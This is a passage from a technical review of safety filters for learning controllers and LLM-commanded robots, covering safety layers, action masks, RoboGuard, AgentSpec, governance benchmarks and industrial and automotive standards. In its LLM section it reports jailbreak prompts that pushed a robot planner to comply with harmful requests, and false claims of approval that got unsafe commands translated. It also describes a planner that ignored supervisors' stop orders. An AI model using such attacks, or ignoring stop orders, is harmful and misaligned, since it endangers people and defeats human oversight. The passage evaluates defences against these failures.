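λ = max{0, (g · a + c − C)/(g · g)}, a_exec = a − λg.

Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 1.2 metres per second, its speed limit is 1.15, and a step lasts a tenth of a second. Each unit of acceleration adds 0.1 metres per second during a step, so g is 0.1. For a proposed acceleration of 1, λ is 15 and the layer outputs −0.5, which brings the speed to 1.15. If the network had wrongly estimated g as 0.2, the layer would output −0.25, and the robot would still be moving at 1.175 metres per second after the step.

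Dalal and colleagues collected 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks. In two tasks, the controller set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a target inside a one-dimensional or three-dimensional box. In the other two, it set the thrust of a spaceship that had to reach a target in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena. They trained ten controllers per task with the safety layer, ran an evaluation episode after each training episode, and reported no violations in the evaluation episodes of any of the 40 runs.

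The controllers with the layer also learned fastest, and in the spaceship tasks they were the only ones that learned to reach the target reliably. Dalal and colleagues also trained controllers without the layer, penalising them for going near the walls instead, and tried six widths for the penalised zone. With every width, many episodes still ended in violations, and no width worked best for all the tasks.

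These results show that a very simple learned model, with a single layer of ten artificial neurons, can be accurate enough for these tasks. They don't guarantee accuracy, because nothing limits g's error in states the data doesn't cover. Even a model's error on data held back from training, the usual test, was a poor guide to how well the safety layer worked. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the predictions became more accurate but the safety layer performed worse.

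The layer also predicts only one step ahead, which isn't enough for a machine with momentum. Dalal and colleagues compensated by starting the corrections when the object was 0.05 from the wall, in a corridor of width 1. With a margin of 5 centimetres and its original brakes, the warehouse robot could stop in time from 0.4 metres per second but not from 1.2, even without a delay.

The data for training the safety layer came from random episodes that ended when the object crossed a limit, so violations could occur before the layer existed. Dalal and colleagues reply that operators of a real plant would set a cautious limit and switch to a backup controller on reaching it. This is sensible, but it requires a safe controller before the layer can be trained.

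Finally, ten runs per task are too few to rule out occasional violations. If each training run had a 25% chance of containing a violation, all ten would still be free of violations about 6% of the time.

### Masks for linked commands

Shrinking each command's range separately is a problem if the limits on two commands depend on each other. A drone with two thrust commands rises according to their sum and tilts according to their difference. It may be safe to set both high or both low, but not one high and the other low. The safe pairs then form a slanted shape, and a rectangle that fits inside it leaves out many of them. For their two-dimensional quadrotor, Stolz and colleagues often couldn't find a suitable rectangle.

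They therefore developed masks for more general convex shapes, meaning shapes without dents or holes. Besides the ray mask, they tested two others. The *generator mask* describes the permissible set as a centre c plus combinations of fixed directions, which are the columns of a matrix G. The network outputs a number from −1 to 1 for each direction, and the mask calculates a_exec = c + Gz from the list z of these numbers. The *distributional mask* cuts off the part of the network's probability distribution that lies outside the permissible set and draws actions from the rest.

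Stolz and colleagues compared the masks with ordinary PPO and with random replacement in four simulated environments, using ten seeds for each. In the "seeker" task, a point had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Two tasks required stabilising a quadrotor, one in two dimensions and the other in three. The fourth task used a two-legged walker with six joint commands and a limit on their combined power. The table gives the average return after training, where higher is better, and the share of all actions that were permissible.

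| | Seeker | 2D quadrotor | 3D quadrotor | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible share of actions | 70% | 28% | 25% | 8% |
| No restriction | −71.0 | −0.80 | −1.00 | 1 |
| Random replacement | −60.2 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 235 |
| Ray mask | −20.5 | −0.26 | −0.63 | 1,942 |
| Generator mask | 18.6 | −0.25 | −0.68 | 1,444 |
| Distributional mask | −13.7 | −0.23 | −0.66 | not tested |

Replacement did about as well as the masks on the quadrotors but much worse on the other tasks, so its lead in the 2023 benchmark doesn't carry over to every problem. Stolz and colleagues suggest, based on the first three tasks, that masking is better than replacement when the permissible set isn't too small. The walker doesn't fit this pattern, since its permissible set was the smallest and the masks still did at least six times as well as replacement. However, the walker's limit was the same in every state,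 which may have made the masks easier to learn with.

The unrestricted walker scored so low because each episode ended as soon as the walker used too much power. Stolz and colleagues trained another walker without enforcing the power limit. It did only slightly better than the one with the ray mask, even though it exceeded the limit almost all the time.

The masks differ greatly in computation time. On the walker, the generator mask multiplied it by 1.6, replacement by 2.5 and the ray mask by 2.7. The distributional mask would have multiplied it by about 170, so there is no result for that mask on this task.

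### Correcting the update for a truncated policy

The distributional mask also had a mathematical flaw, which Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, set out to fix. After the mask has cut off the forbidden part, the probability density of a permissible action is

π_s(a | s) = π(a | s)/Z,

where Z is the probability that the original distribution assigns to the permissible set. PPO adjusts the network by using the gradient of log π_s, which equals log π − log Z. The 2024 version left out the gradient of log Z because it was too difficult to calculate.

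Omitting the Z term can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose the robot's network outputs a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the permitted range is again −3 to −0.5. Only 6.7% of the distribution lies in that range, and that part averages about −0.94. The robot brakes at −0.5, and this turns out better than expected. The network should therefore make gentle braking more likely by raising its mean. The correct gradient with respect to the mean is −0.5 − (−0.94) = 0.44, so the mean rises. Without the Z term, the gradient is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, so the mean falls and the robot becomes more likely to brake hard.

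If the permissible set is a box and the network chooses each command independently, Z has an exact formula. For other convex shapes, Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff approximate Z with a box inside the shape, a box around it, or a weighted average of the two.

They also made the sampling faster. The simplest way to draw a permissible action is to keep drawing from the original distribution until one falls in the permissible set, which takes about 15 attempts in the example. But if only 1% of the distribution were permissible, all of the first 100 attempts would fail more than a third of the time. After a fixed number of failed attempts, their program therefore switches to a random walk inside the permissible set, which is slower but has a predictable running time.

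The experiments used PPO and SAC on two-dimensional and three-dimensional seeker tasks and a two-dimensional quadrotor, with ten runs for each version of the method. On the seeker tasks, controllers trained without the correction struggled or failed to learn, while the corrected versions did much better. The quadrotor results were less consistent. With PPO and more general shapes, the uncorrected version did slightly better than the approximations, although the exact formula for boxes did best.

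Approximating Z with the box around the shape often gave the highest returns, even though this had larger errors in most of the separate numerical tests. Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff attribute this to numerical problems when Z is very small, since the box is larger than the shape and so gives a larger estimate. The comparison covers only versions of truncation, so it doesn't show whether a corrected distributional mask is better than a ray mask or replacement.

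### Masks that speed up training

A mask can also serve mainly to save training time. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained a controller to drive a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one version, the controller chose from 22 actions, each combining one of 11 steering positions with one of two throttle settings. *Dynamic masking* allowed only steering positions within two steps of the current one, which left at most ten actions. In another version, called relative steering, the controller chose how much to change the steering position.

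Delavari and colleagues trained nine versions for 4 million steps each and tested the five most promising on 11 routes, with five drives per route. The version with relative steering and the narrower range began to converge after about a million steps, roughly twice as fast as the unmasked version with the same range.

In the driving experiments, the dynamic mask and relative steering completed every drive on straight roads, compared with 50% for the unmasked version. On routes with one turn, the unmasked version had the highest success rate, followed by relative steering at 70% and the dynamic mask at 25%. On routes with several turns, all three completed 50% of drives.

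These percentages come from only 20 drives each for the straight and one-turn routes and ten for those with several turns. The controller always chose its most probable action during the tests, so repeated drives on the same route may have been nearly identical. A success rate of 25% on four routes could therefore mean that the car completed one route every time and never completed the others.

The mask doesn't prevent collisions, because it depends only on the current steering position. The car could still drive into a wall as long as it turned the wheel gradually, and none of the available actions applies the brakes. The car learned to drive carefully through penalties for collisions and for leaving the lane.

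### Correcting the action or the observation

In the experiments above, the filter has an accurate estimate of the machine's state. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) tests what happens when small drones receive poor satellite positions. Tall buildings can block or reflect the signals, and someone may jam or fake them.

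In each episode, about 65 simulated delivery drones flew along fixed routes that crossed and merged. At each step, a drone could only hold its speed or raise or lower it by about 2.6 metres per second. Two drones that came within 100 metres of each other counted as a near mid-air collision. Zongo and Wei used a controller trained with accurate positions, which had almost no such encounters when positions were accurate.

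They then corrupted the positions by up to 60 metres along each axis and the speeds by up to 2 metres per second, scaled by a severity R from 0 to 1. An adversary chose the errors to make nearby drones seem farther away and less likely to meet. At full severity, two drones 80 metres apart along one axis could appear 200 metres apart.

Both filters first calculate the most dangerous situation consistent with the measurements. If two drones appear to be 200 metres apart along one axis and the filter assumes a severity of 0.5, each position may be wrong by 30 metres, so the drones may be only 140 metres apart.

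*Action filtering* lets the controller choose a command from the uncorrected measurements, then checks that command against a barrier condition for the worst case. If the command fails, the filter substitutes the closest one that meets the condition. If no command meets it, the filter picks the one that violates it least. *Observation filtering* gives the controller the worst-case positions and speeds and leaves its command unchanged. In the example, the controller would respond as if the other drone were 140 metres away.

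Observation filtering reduced near mid-air collisions by 90%, while action filtering made almost no difference. Zongo and Wei conclude that a controller that has learned to avoid other drones should keep making the decisions but be given better information. This is plausible. At 140 metres, for example, the barrier condition might still permit a drone to hold its speed, so the action filter would do nothing, but the controller might have learned to slow down at that distance because another route merges ahead.

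However, the result doesn't show that action filters generally fail with poor sensing. Zongo and Wei found that their filter's performance depended heavily on how they wrote the barrier condition. The filter also had only three commands to choose from, and a drone that can't turn may have no safe command. Dean and colleagues' proof for their robust barrier filter covers cases where a valid command exists.

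Observation filtering has no such proof because its safety depends on how the network responds. The corrected input may also be unlike anything in the training data, for example if every nearby drone suddenly appears closer. A system could combine the two methods by giving the controller the worst-case positions as input and applying a barrier check to its output, which would still apply if the network responded badly.

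### Controllers that rely on the filter

A filter that is present throughout training becomes part of the environment the network learns from. Suppose the filter replaces every forbidden proposal with full braking, and the program keeps naive records. Near the crate, a proposal to accelerate at 2 then has the same effect as a proposal to brake at −3, so the network can learn to output 2 whenever it needs to stop. If someone later switches the filter off, or the filter fails to detect the crate, the robot accelerates into it.

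Krasowski and colleagues measured how often the filter still had to intervene after training. On the pendulum, when the filter used projection and the executed action was recorded for training, it changed 76% of the continuous PPO controller's actions and 28% of the discrete one's. The figure was practically zero for TD3, an off-policy algorithm, and also for both PPO controllers when they had trained with a penalty. All of these controllers were equally safe with the filter running, so counting violations alone would not have shown the difference.

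A low intervention rate doesn't prove that the network has learned the limits. A well-balanced pendulum stays far from its limits, so the filter rarely intervenes, whatever the network would output near them. A better test would start the pendulum close to its limits and record the network's proposed actions without carrying them out.

A mask over a finite list gives the network even less information about the limit. Forbidden actions are never taken, so the network can't learn from their results to make them less probable. Krasowski and colleagues suggest studying whether controllers would learn better if they received information about how the mask has reduced their choices.

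### Small models and known dynamics

Most tasks in these experiments have few state variables, and the permissible set usually comes from the same equations as the simulation. In the 2023 benchmark, the quadrotor's disturbances came from exactly the range its safe set allowed for. A real drone may meet a stronger gust or carry an unbalanced load.

Krasowski and colleagues argue that their results probably transfer, because engineers often describe complicated machines with simple models and add a disturbance term for everything the model leaves out. Conformance checking can then test the model. This argument is good for the safety result, provided the disturbance term is large enough, but weaker for the comparison between methods, because a larger disturbance term shrinks the permissible set and the lead of one method over another varied greatly between tasks.

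The calculations also become harder for larger machines. Krasowski and colleagues had to convert their safe set into a list of inequalities, which they say takes too much computation for systems with many variables. In their survey, they found 47 studies of learning controllers with hard safety guarantees, and only a handful included experiments on physical machines.

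## Tests on robots and machines commanded by language models

A language model can also control a machine, which lets people instruct the machine in ordinary words. The model often works as a planner, writing a sequence of calls to functions that engineers supply, such as "go to this place" or "inspect this object", which conventional software turns into motion. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs the movements themselves, without such a list of functions. According to *Your Model Already Knows* (2026), some of these models output movements as tokens, as if they were text, while others use *diffusion*, which turns random noise into a movement step by step.

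Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but Qin and colleagues cite a benchmark of hazardous robot tasks in which even the most cautious system refused only 10%. Some developers add a *content guardrail*, a second model that screens text for harmful wording. This screening is limited because the danger often depends on the robot's surroundings, which the text may not describe. For example, "Drive to aisle 3" is harmless if the aisle is empty but dangerous if someone is kneeling there.

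### The same command in two states

Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, measured this limitation for commands to industrial controllers. One command is "Set machine speed to 100 RPM", for a machine with a light curtain, a set of beams that detects anyone reaching in. The interlock rules allow the command when the curtain is clear and forbid it when something interrupts a beam. Taukoor and colleagues built 15 pairs of states like this for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. The two states in each pair require opposite answers to the same command, and in 12 of the pairs they differ in a single variable.

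A short proof shows that the text of a command can't be enough. Let σ(c, s) be the correct answer to command c in state s, and suppose that

σ(c, s₁) = allow and σ(c, s₂) = deny.

A filter that reads only the text computes some answer f(c). This answer is the same in both states, so it is wrong in one of them. Guessing doesn't help. If the filter answers "allow" with probability q, it is right with probability q in s₁ and 1 − q in s₂, so on average it gets

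q + (1 − q) = 1

of the two answers right. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting both right is q(1 − q), which is never more than one in four. The proof makes no assumption about the filter's size or training, so it applies to the largest language model as much as to a list of forbidden words.

In the experiment, four models had to answer "allow" or "deny". They received the command alone, then the command with the machine's rules, and finally the command with the rules and the current state. Taukoor and colleagues called each model five times per case and scored the most frequent answer. A pair counted only if both answers were correct.

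| Model | Pairs solved, text only | Pairs solved, with rules | Pairs solved, with rules and state | Unsafe commands allowed, with state | Safe commands refused, with state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 1 of 33 | 1 of 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 4 of 33 | 3 of 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 20 of 33 | 2 of 17 |
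| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 1 of 33 | 15 of 17 |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and denial rates that Taukoor and colleagues report for 50 cases, including the 30 in the pairs. Without state information, the model solved three pairs by luck, because it received identical prompts for both states and its answers varied between calls.

The paired score shows differences between models that accuracy does not. With text alone, Mistral 24B denied every command and Mistral 7B allowed every command. Their accuracies differed, at 66% and 34%, only because two thirds of the cases were unsafe. With rules and state, Llama answered 34 of the 50 cases correctly and Mistral 7B answered 28, although Llama refused almost everything and solved no pairs.

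Taukoor and colleagues swapped the two states in each pair to test whether the models used the state values. Mistral 24B then reversed both answers correctly in 14 pairs, Qwen in 11, Mistral 7B in four and Llama in one. This is good evidence that Mistral 24B and Qwen responded to the values and not merely to a longer prompt, though it doesn't show how they reached their answers.

Rules without state help when the command itself contains the fact that determines whether it should be allowed. Of 35 commands that requested a value outside the permitted range, Mistral 7B denied 8 without the rules and 32 with them. Mistral 24B already denied all 35 without the rules, but with them it allowed 31 of 49 harmless commands that it had previously refused.

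Two content guardrails, given neither rules nor state, did poorly. Llama Guard 3 flagged none of a group of 28 commands that depended on interlocks. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12 of them, but also 26 of the 49 harmless commands.

### Why 15 out of 15 proves little

A simple program that applied the rules directly solved all 15 pairs and answered all 50 cases correctly. It did much better than the language models, but the same rules had determined the correct answers. If a rule allowed the tank to fill to 95% when it can safely hold only 85%, the answer key would contain the same mistake, and the program would still get full marks. Taukoor and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The perfect score confirms that the rules and state contain enough information to decide each case, but not that the decisions would keep a real machine safe.

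There are also reasons to be cautious about the other scores. The four models have public weights and 7 to 24 billion parameters, and larger models may well make better use of the state. Even if the 15 pairs were a random sample, 13 correct would be compatible with a true success rate from about 60% to 98%. Taukoor and colleagues wrote most of the rules, taking only those for the filling station from a real controller program. They scored the models' replies and never sent a command to a machine. The state values were also complete, current and clearly named, which real sensor data may not be.

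Regardless of these scores, the final check has to receive the machine's current state from a trusted source. Once it has that state and exact rules, an ordinary program can apply them, and using a language model instead would only add the possibility of a wrong answer. However, many rules for robots, such as "Do not harm anyone", don't specify exactly which commands they forbid.

### RoboGuard

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, use a language model to make such rules exact. Their system, RoboGuard, starts from general rules set by the designer, which in the experiments were to respect privacy, harm no one and avoid hazardous areas. It also receives the robot's list of functions and a map of the regions and objects around it. From these, a language model writes formulas in temporal logic. If the map shows a person in aisle 3 and the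 robot's task is to ram someone, for example, the formula might be

G ¬goto(aisle 3).

A program converts the formulas into an automaton and runs the planner's proposed steps through it. If the plan satisfies the formulas, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the program substitutes a plan that does. The language model that writes the formulas never receives the user's messages, so those messages can't cause it to drop a rule.

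Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o. They wrote ten versions of each of seven harmful requests, such as blocking an emergency exit or secretly watching someone, and ran each version on three kinds of simulated map. When users asked plainly, the unguarded planner complied in 1.3% of runs. With prompts written to get around its training, it complied in up to 92.3%, and RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%. Attackers who could adapt their prompts to the guard succeeded in 2.5% of runs, or 5.2% if they could also see its internal formulas and the map.

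The test was repeated on a real wheeled robot, a Clearpath Jackal, with 35 harmful requests. All the crafted prompts succeeded without the guard, and none succeeded with it. If the trials were independent, the guard's true failure rate could still be as high as 8%, but they probably weren't, because the 35 requests were five versions of each of seven requests.

In one hardware trial, the robot's task was to find a person and collide with them. Its map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard wrote no rule against the collision and let the robot explore. Once the robot found a person, RoboGuard added a rule and blocked the approach. This is sensible, but the protection begins only when the person appears on the map.

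The robot completed all ten safe tasks both with and without the guard. The tasks involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they hardly tested whether the guard was too cautious. A better test would include safe requests that resemble harmful ones, such as fetching a hammer for a repair.

### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses exact rules that people write in advance. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response, such as stopping, asking the user or taking a corrective action. One rule applies whenever a household robot is about to pour a liquid. The program checks whether the target is on a list of things that are allowed to get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot if it isn't.

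Wang and colleagues tested 12 hand-written rules on 250 hazardous instructions from a benchmark for household robots. Without the rules, the robot carried out between 15% and 79% of the instructions in nine of the ten hazard categories, and none in the tenth. With the rules, it carried out no hazardous instruction in any category. The success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% without the rules to 54.3% with them. Checking a rule's condition took about a millisecond.

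The perfect result is less surprising given that Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the benchmark. Many instructions follow the same pattern, so the pouring rule alone stopped 96 of them. The robot may pour only onto objects on a list of things that may get wet, which rules out any object that nobody thought to include. A list of forbidden targets would instead allow pouring onto any object left off it.

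### Approval is not the end of an action

RoboGuard and AgentSpec mostly control whether a step may begin, but things can go wrong after it starts, such as a person walking into the workspace or a gripper pressing too hard. Qin and colleagues therefore tested a governance layer that also monitors each movement and manages the recovery afterwards. They ran 1,000 randomised trials per method in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using a robot arm on a mobile base. Tasks included driving to a point, grasping fragile objects, and fetching and delivering. Half of the trials included an attempted unauthorised action, such as entering a forbidden zone, and the other half included problems that arose during a movement.

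| Method | Unauthorised actions stopped | Violations detected during a movement | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Fixed rules checked in advance | 60% | 0% | 46% |
| Separate checks inside each skill | 60% | 35% | 58% |
| Filter modelled on AutoRT | 96% | 0% | 32% |
| Filter modelled on RoboGuard | 96% | 0% | 38% |
| Full governance layer | 96% | 61% | 91% |

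The AutoRT system screens a robot's tasks against a written "constitution". In simulation tests reported by Qin and colleagues, no method refused a permitted action. They attribute this to the simulation's clear boundary between permitted and forbidden requests, and expect wrongful refusals in real use.

The 61% reflects a setting in the simulation, the probability of detecting a violation, and not how well a sensor works. When Qin and colleagues raised this setting from 0 to 1, the detection rate rose from 0% to 96%. The layer detected people who came too close in only 25% of cases, because it activated that check only in the profile for workspaces shared with people. This gap is worrying because someone may also enter a workspace that isn't officially shared.

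The comparison is also unfair to the real RoboGuard because the simulated version has no monitoring after approval, whereas the original added a rule when a person appeared on its map. However, the original doesn't monitor force or speed during a movement either. Each trial drew its capability at random from a list, so the experiment shows how the checks handle proposals but not what a language model would propose.

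### EmbodiedGovBench

*EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compares four planners, rather than filters, in 125 scenarios in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. The first planner chose whatever seemed most likely to complete the task. The second was modelled on SayCan, in which a language model suggests actions and another component scores how feasible each one is. The third, modelled on Code as Policies, wrote short programs to combine the robot's skills. The fourth was the first planner with added checks of permissions, changing conditions and software versions.

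In 25 of the scenarios, the rules restricted some of the robot's capabilities, for example by forbidding it to pick up a knife without supervision.

| System | Unauthorised use of capabilities | Tasks completed in these 25 scenarios | Tasks completed in all 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 34.1% | 100% | 89.6% |
| Modelled on SayCan | 4.7% | 100% | 89.6% |
| Modelled on Code as Policies | 34.1% | 100% | 88.0% |
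| With permission checks | 0% | 84% | 69.6% |

The SayCan-style system has no rules about permission, and it looks fairly safe largely because of an assumption that actions outside its training get a low feasibility score. Many of those actions happened to be restricted. A robot that had practised with knives would lack this protection, because the score measures capability, not permission. The governed system's zero for unauthorised actions is also partly circular, because the table of permissions that its filter follows also determines which actions count as unauthorised. A filter that follows the table faithfully can't fail.

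*EmbodiedGovBench* doesn't report how often the checks blocked a permitted action. The governed system failed four of the 25 tasks with restricted capabilities, but five of the 25 were deliberate dilemmas in which no action satisfied every rule. Anywhere from none to all four of the failures could therefore have been justified refusals.

Task success is also a poor measure of how much governance impairs performance, because it penalizes a robot for stopping when told to. In 25 other scenarios, a supervisor intervened during the task, for instance with an order to stop. The governed system always complied and completed 52% of its tasks, while the task-only system ignored every order and completed 100%. These scenarios account for almost half of the governed system's overall loss in task success.

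### Filters for vision-language-action models

A rule such as "do not pick up the knife" is hard to apply to a vision-language-action model, because the model outputs a stream of small movements with no "pick up" command. A control barrier function suits this output because it limits the movements themselves. According to *Your Model Already Knows*, the plug-in safety layer in *VLSA* (2025) enforces collision limits on the model's movements while the robot is running.

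Suppose the model outputs a velocity for the robot's gripper, which is 12 centimetres from a vase and must stay at least 2 centimetres away. If h is the remaining distance beyond this margin, h is 10 centimetres and shrinks at the speed v of the approach. With α = 2 per second, the barrier condition becomes

v ≤ αh = 0.2 metres per second.

If the model outputs 0.3 metres per second towards the vase and 0.1 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the vase to 0.2 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. This calculation assumes the arm follows velocity commands almost instantly, so for a heavy arm it would also need the braking term.

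A filter that calculates only the gripper's distance from obstacles may let the elbow knock over a lamp. *VLPSA* (2026) therefore aims to protect the robot's full body, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) covers several links of the arm and moving hazards.

The filter also has to distinguish obstacles from the object the robot is supposed to pick up, which depends on the instruction. If the robot is told to fetch a cup, the filter must let it touch the cup but keep it from hitting a vase. The attention-guided filter in *Your Model Already Knows* uses the model's *attention*, the internal weights that determine how strongly each part of the input affects the output. Because the filter relies on the model it guards, one error in the model can affect both the robot's movement and the filter.

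Filters that combine language with physical limits have had mixed results. Of the two described earlier, the filter by Brunke and colleagues had no rule violations in trials, but the learned filter that received its rule as a sentence let the robot touch the forbidden object in some runs. The first filter calculated explicit regions around objects, while the second used a network to interpret the rule. The tasks and robots also differed, so the results don't establish that the difference in method caused the gap.

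### What each kind of guard misses

RoboGuard's seven harmful requests show that the two kinds of limit overlap little. A distance filter would stop a robot from ramming a person, and could keep it out of a forbidden zone if someone marked the zone as a wall. The filter would not stop the robot from parking in front of an emergency exit or secretly following someone at a distance, since neither involves a collision. It might not stop the robot from pushing a shelf onto someone unless it also predicted where the shelf would fall.

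Rules have the opposite weakness, since they don't determine how early the robot has to brake. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that temporal logic may be unsuitable where the robot's dynamics are critical to safety. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes SAFER, a design that uses both kinds of protection. A second language model adds safety checks to the plan, and barrier functions then adjust the motion.

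The methods also reduce task success by different amounts. AgentSpec's rules reduced success on safe tasks by about four percentage points, and the checks in *EmbodiedGovBench* reduced overall success by 20 points, though part of that reduction was justified. RoboGuard caused no measured reduction on ten easy tasks, but each check requires a language model call and about 4,300 tokens. That is acceptable when the robot makes a new plan, but too slow for a barrier filter that corrects movements many times a second.

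### When the translation is wrong

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always produces a plan that satisfies its formulas. The proof doesn't cover whether the formulas are right, and they trace RoboGuard's failures to formulas that were missing or wrong. To write the right formulas in some tests, the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. When they stopped the model from reasoning step by step before it wrote its formulas, the success rate of attacks in the office environment rose from 4.3% to 12.8%. It reached 25.7% when they also made the model's output more random, although the automaton that enforced the formulas was equally sound in every case.

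Wang and colleagues found similar errors when OpenAI's o1 model wrote the AgentSpec rules. They report that the rules for household robots stopped 95.56% of risky cases in a test on unseen instructions. Elsewhere they call the same figure precision, meaning the share of blocked actions that were dangerous. There they give the share of dangerous actions the rules caught as 70.96%. The two descriptions can't both be right, and if the second is correct, the rules missed 29% of dangerous actions.

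One rule meant to prevent harmful spills banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Another was supposed to stop the robot from misplacing a lit candle but never checked whether the robot was holding one. A third did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to heat.

Wang and colleagues also tested the rules on a driving system. Hand-written rules prevented violations in all eight scenarios, and the model's rules did so in five, failing in both scenarios with traffic lights. The model's collision rule commanded a sudden stop when an obstacle was within five metres. This was enough in the test, but a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop, even without delay. The rule needed to calculate the stopping distance from the car's speed instead of using a fixed threshold.

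The description of the state can be wrong as well. RoboGuard needs an accurate map, and Ravichandran and colleagues warn that a badly corrupted map would cause safety failures. If the robot's perception misses one person in 20, RoboGuard lacks the information to write a rule about that person, however well its language model reasons. Shielding that model from the user's messages doesn't prevent this, because the error enters through the map.

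A user can also describe the state falsely. Taukoor and colleagues tested ten commands that claimed, without evidence, that someone had approved the action. A language model that translated requests into controller commands proposed an action for all ten, even after they instructed it to refuse unsafe requests. The instruction reduced the number of out-of-range commands that the model translated, from 30 of 35 to 7 of 35. The model could compare a requested value with a range in its prompt, but it had no way to check whether an approval was genuine.

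These errors suggest limiting what the language model may decide. The position of a guard or the level in a tank should come from a sensor, and an approval should come from a system that records who gave it. A model can still draft rules if a person reviews them before they take effect, as Wang and colleagues intend. A person can review 12 household rules that stay the same for months, but not the formulas that RoboGuard rewrites whenever the robot's map changes. The designer can supplement those formulas with a few fixed limits that the model cannot alter, such as the warehouse robot's stopping distance and the list of zones it may never enter.

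## Standards, operating records and accident investigations

Factories restricted robots' movements long before anyone trained a controller for them. ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots, and a new edition appeared in February 2025. *Robotics*, iTeh Standards' summary of the second part, lists minimum separation distances, speed limits, and interlocks that prevent a robot from starting or restarting. According to IBF Solutions, this part now includes ISO/TS 15066, formerly a separate specification for robots that share a workspace with people.

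### Separation distance and reduced speed

One method from ISO/TS 15066 is *speed and separation monitoring*. Sensors measure the distance between a person and the robot, and the robot has to slow down or stop before the distance falls below a minimum. For constant speeds, the minimum is

S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

Here v_h is the speed of the person towards the robot and v_r the speed of the robot towards the person. The system takes T_r seconds to react, and the robot then needs T_s seconds and a distance S_s to stop. C is how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor registers it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the designer has to assume 1.6 metres per second. The formula is the stopping distance from the earlier sections plus the distance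 the person covers before the robot stops.

Suppose a robot arm moves towards a worker at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 to stop, travelling 0.15 metres while braking. In those 0.4 seconds, the worker may walk 0.64 metres and the arm moves 0.25 metres in total. With 0.2 metres for C, 0.1 for Z_d and 0.05 for Z_r, the minimum distance is 1.24 metres. If the arm slows to 0.25 metres per second and brakes equally hard, the minimum falls to 0.66 metres, mostly because the worker has less time to approach.

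A running worker would exceed the assumed walking speed. If the worker ran at 3 metres per second, the worker and the arm would together cover 1.45 metres before the arm stopped, so they could collide even if every measurement were exact.

A technician who programs the arm often has to stand closer than this. ISO 10218 therefore has a manual mode in which the tool may move at no more than 0.25 metres per second, and only while the technician holds an *enabling device*, a switch that stops the arm when released. This limit is discrete because it depends on the selected mode and not on the distance to the technician. If the technician takes half a second to let go, the arm moves about 16 centimetres before it stops, so the rule doesn't protect a hand 10 centimetres away and relies on a trained person watching the arm.

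Both limits can apply to a learned controller. The standard also covers how reliably the protective functions must work. According to IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition puts very weak robots in a separate class with lower requirements, usually "performance level b". ISO 13849-1 defines this level as between three and ten dangerous failures per million hours.

### Speed and detection range in Regulation 157

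UN Regulation No. 157 contains a similar calculation for cars with automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake for long periods without driver input. Countries that apply the regulation use it to approve new vehicle models. According to the United Nations treaty record, it entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour. An amended version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 if the sensors can detect objects far enough ahead.

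The first two columns below come from the regulation, which bases its distances on braking at 5 metres per second squared. The other two follow from them by arithmetic:

| Maximum speed | Minimum detection range | Braking distance | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

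A computer can react in half a second, but at the higher speeds the table leaves little margin for anything else.

The manufacturer declares the detection range and the maximum speed, but the car is not always allowed to drive that fast. It must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, and must adapt its maximum speed to its actual detection range and braking. If fog cuts the range to 60 metres, the table gives a limit of 80 kilometres per hour. If a slippery road limits braking to 3 metres per second squared, a car with a range of 150 metres and a delay of half a second can drive at about 103 kilometres per hour.

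The regulation requires continuous self-checks for faults and for the sensors' range, which is close to the capability monitoring described earlier. After the engine starts, for instance, the system has to detect at least one object at or beyond the declared range. The declared range must also allow for wear over the vehicle's lifetime. But the regulation doesn't prescribe how a car should measure its grip before it brakes. Manufacturers have to demonstrate their own method to the inspectors, so the strength of this safeguard depends largely on how thoroughly the inspectors examine it.

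The regulation also limits what the system must protect against. If another car cuts into the lane, the system has to avoid a collision only if the time until impact exceeds

v_rel/(2 · 6) + 0.35 seconds,

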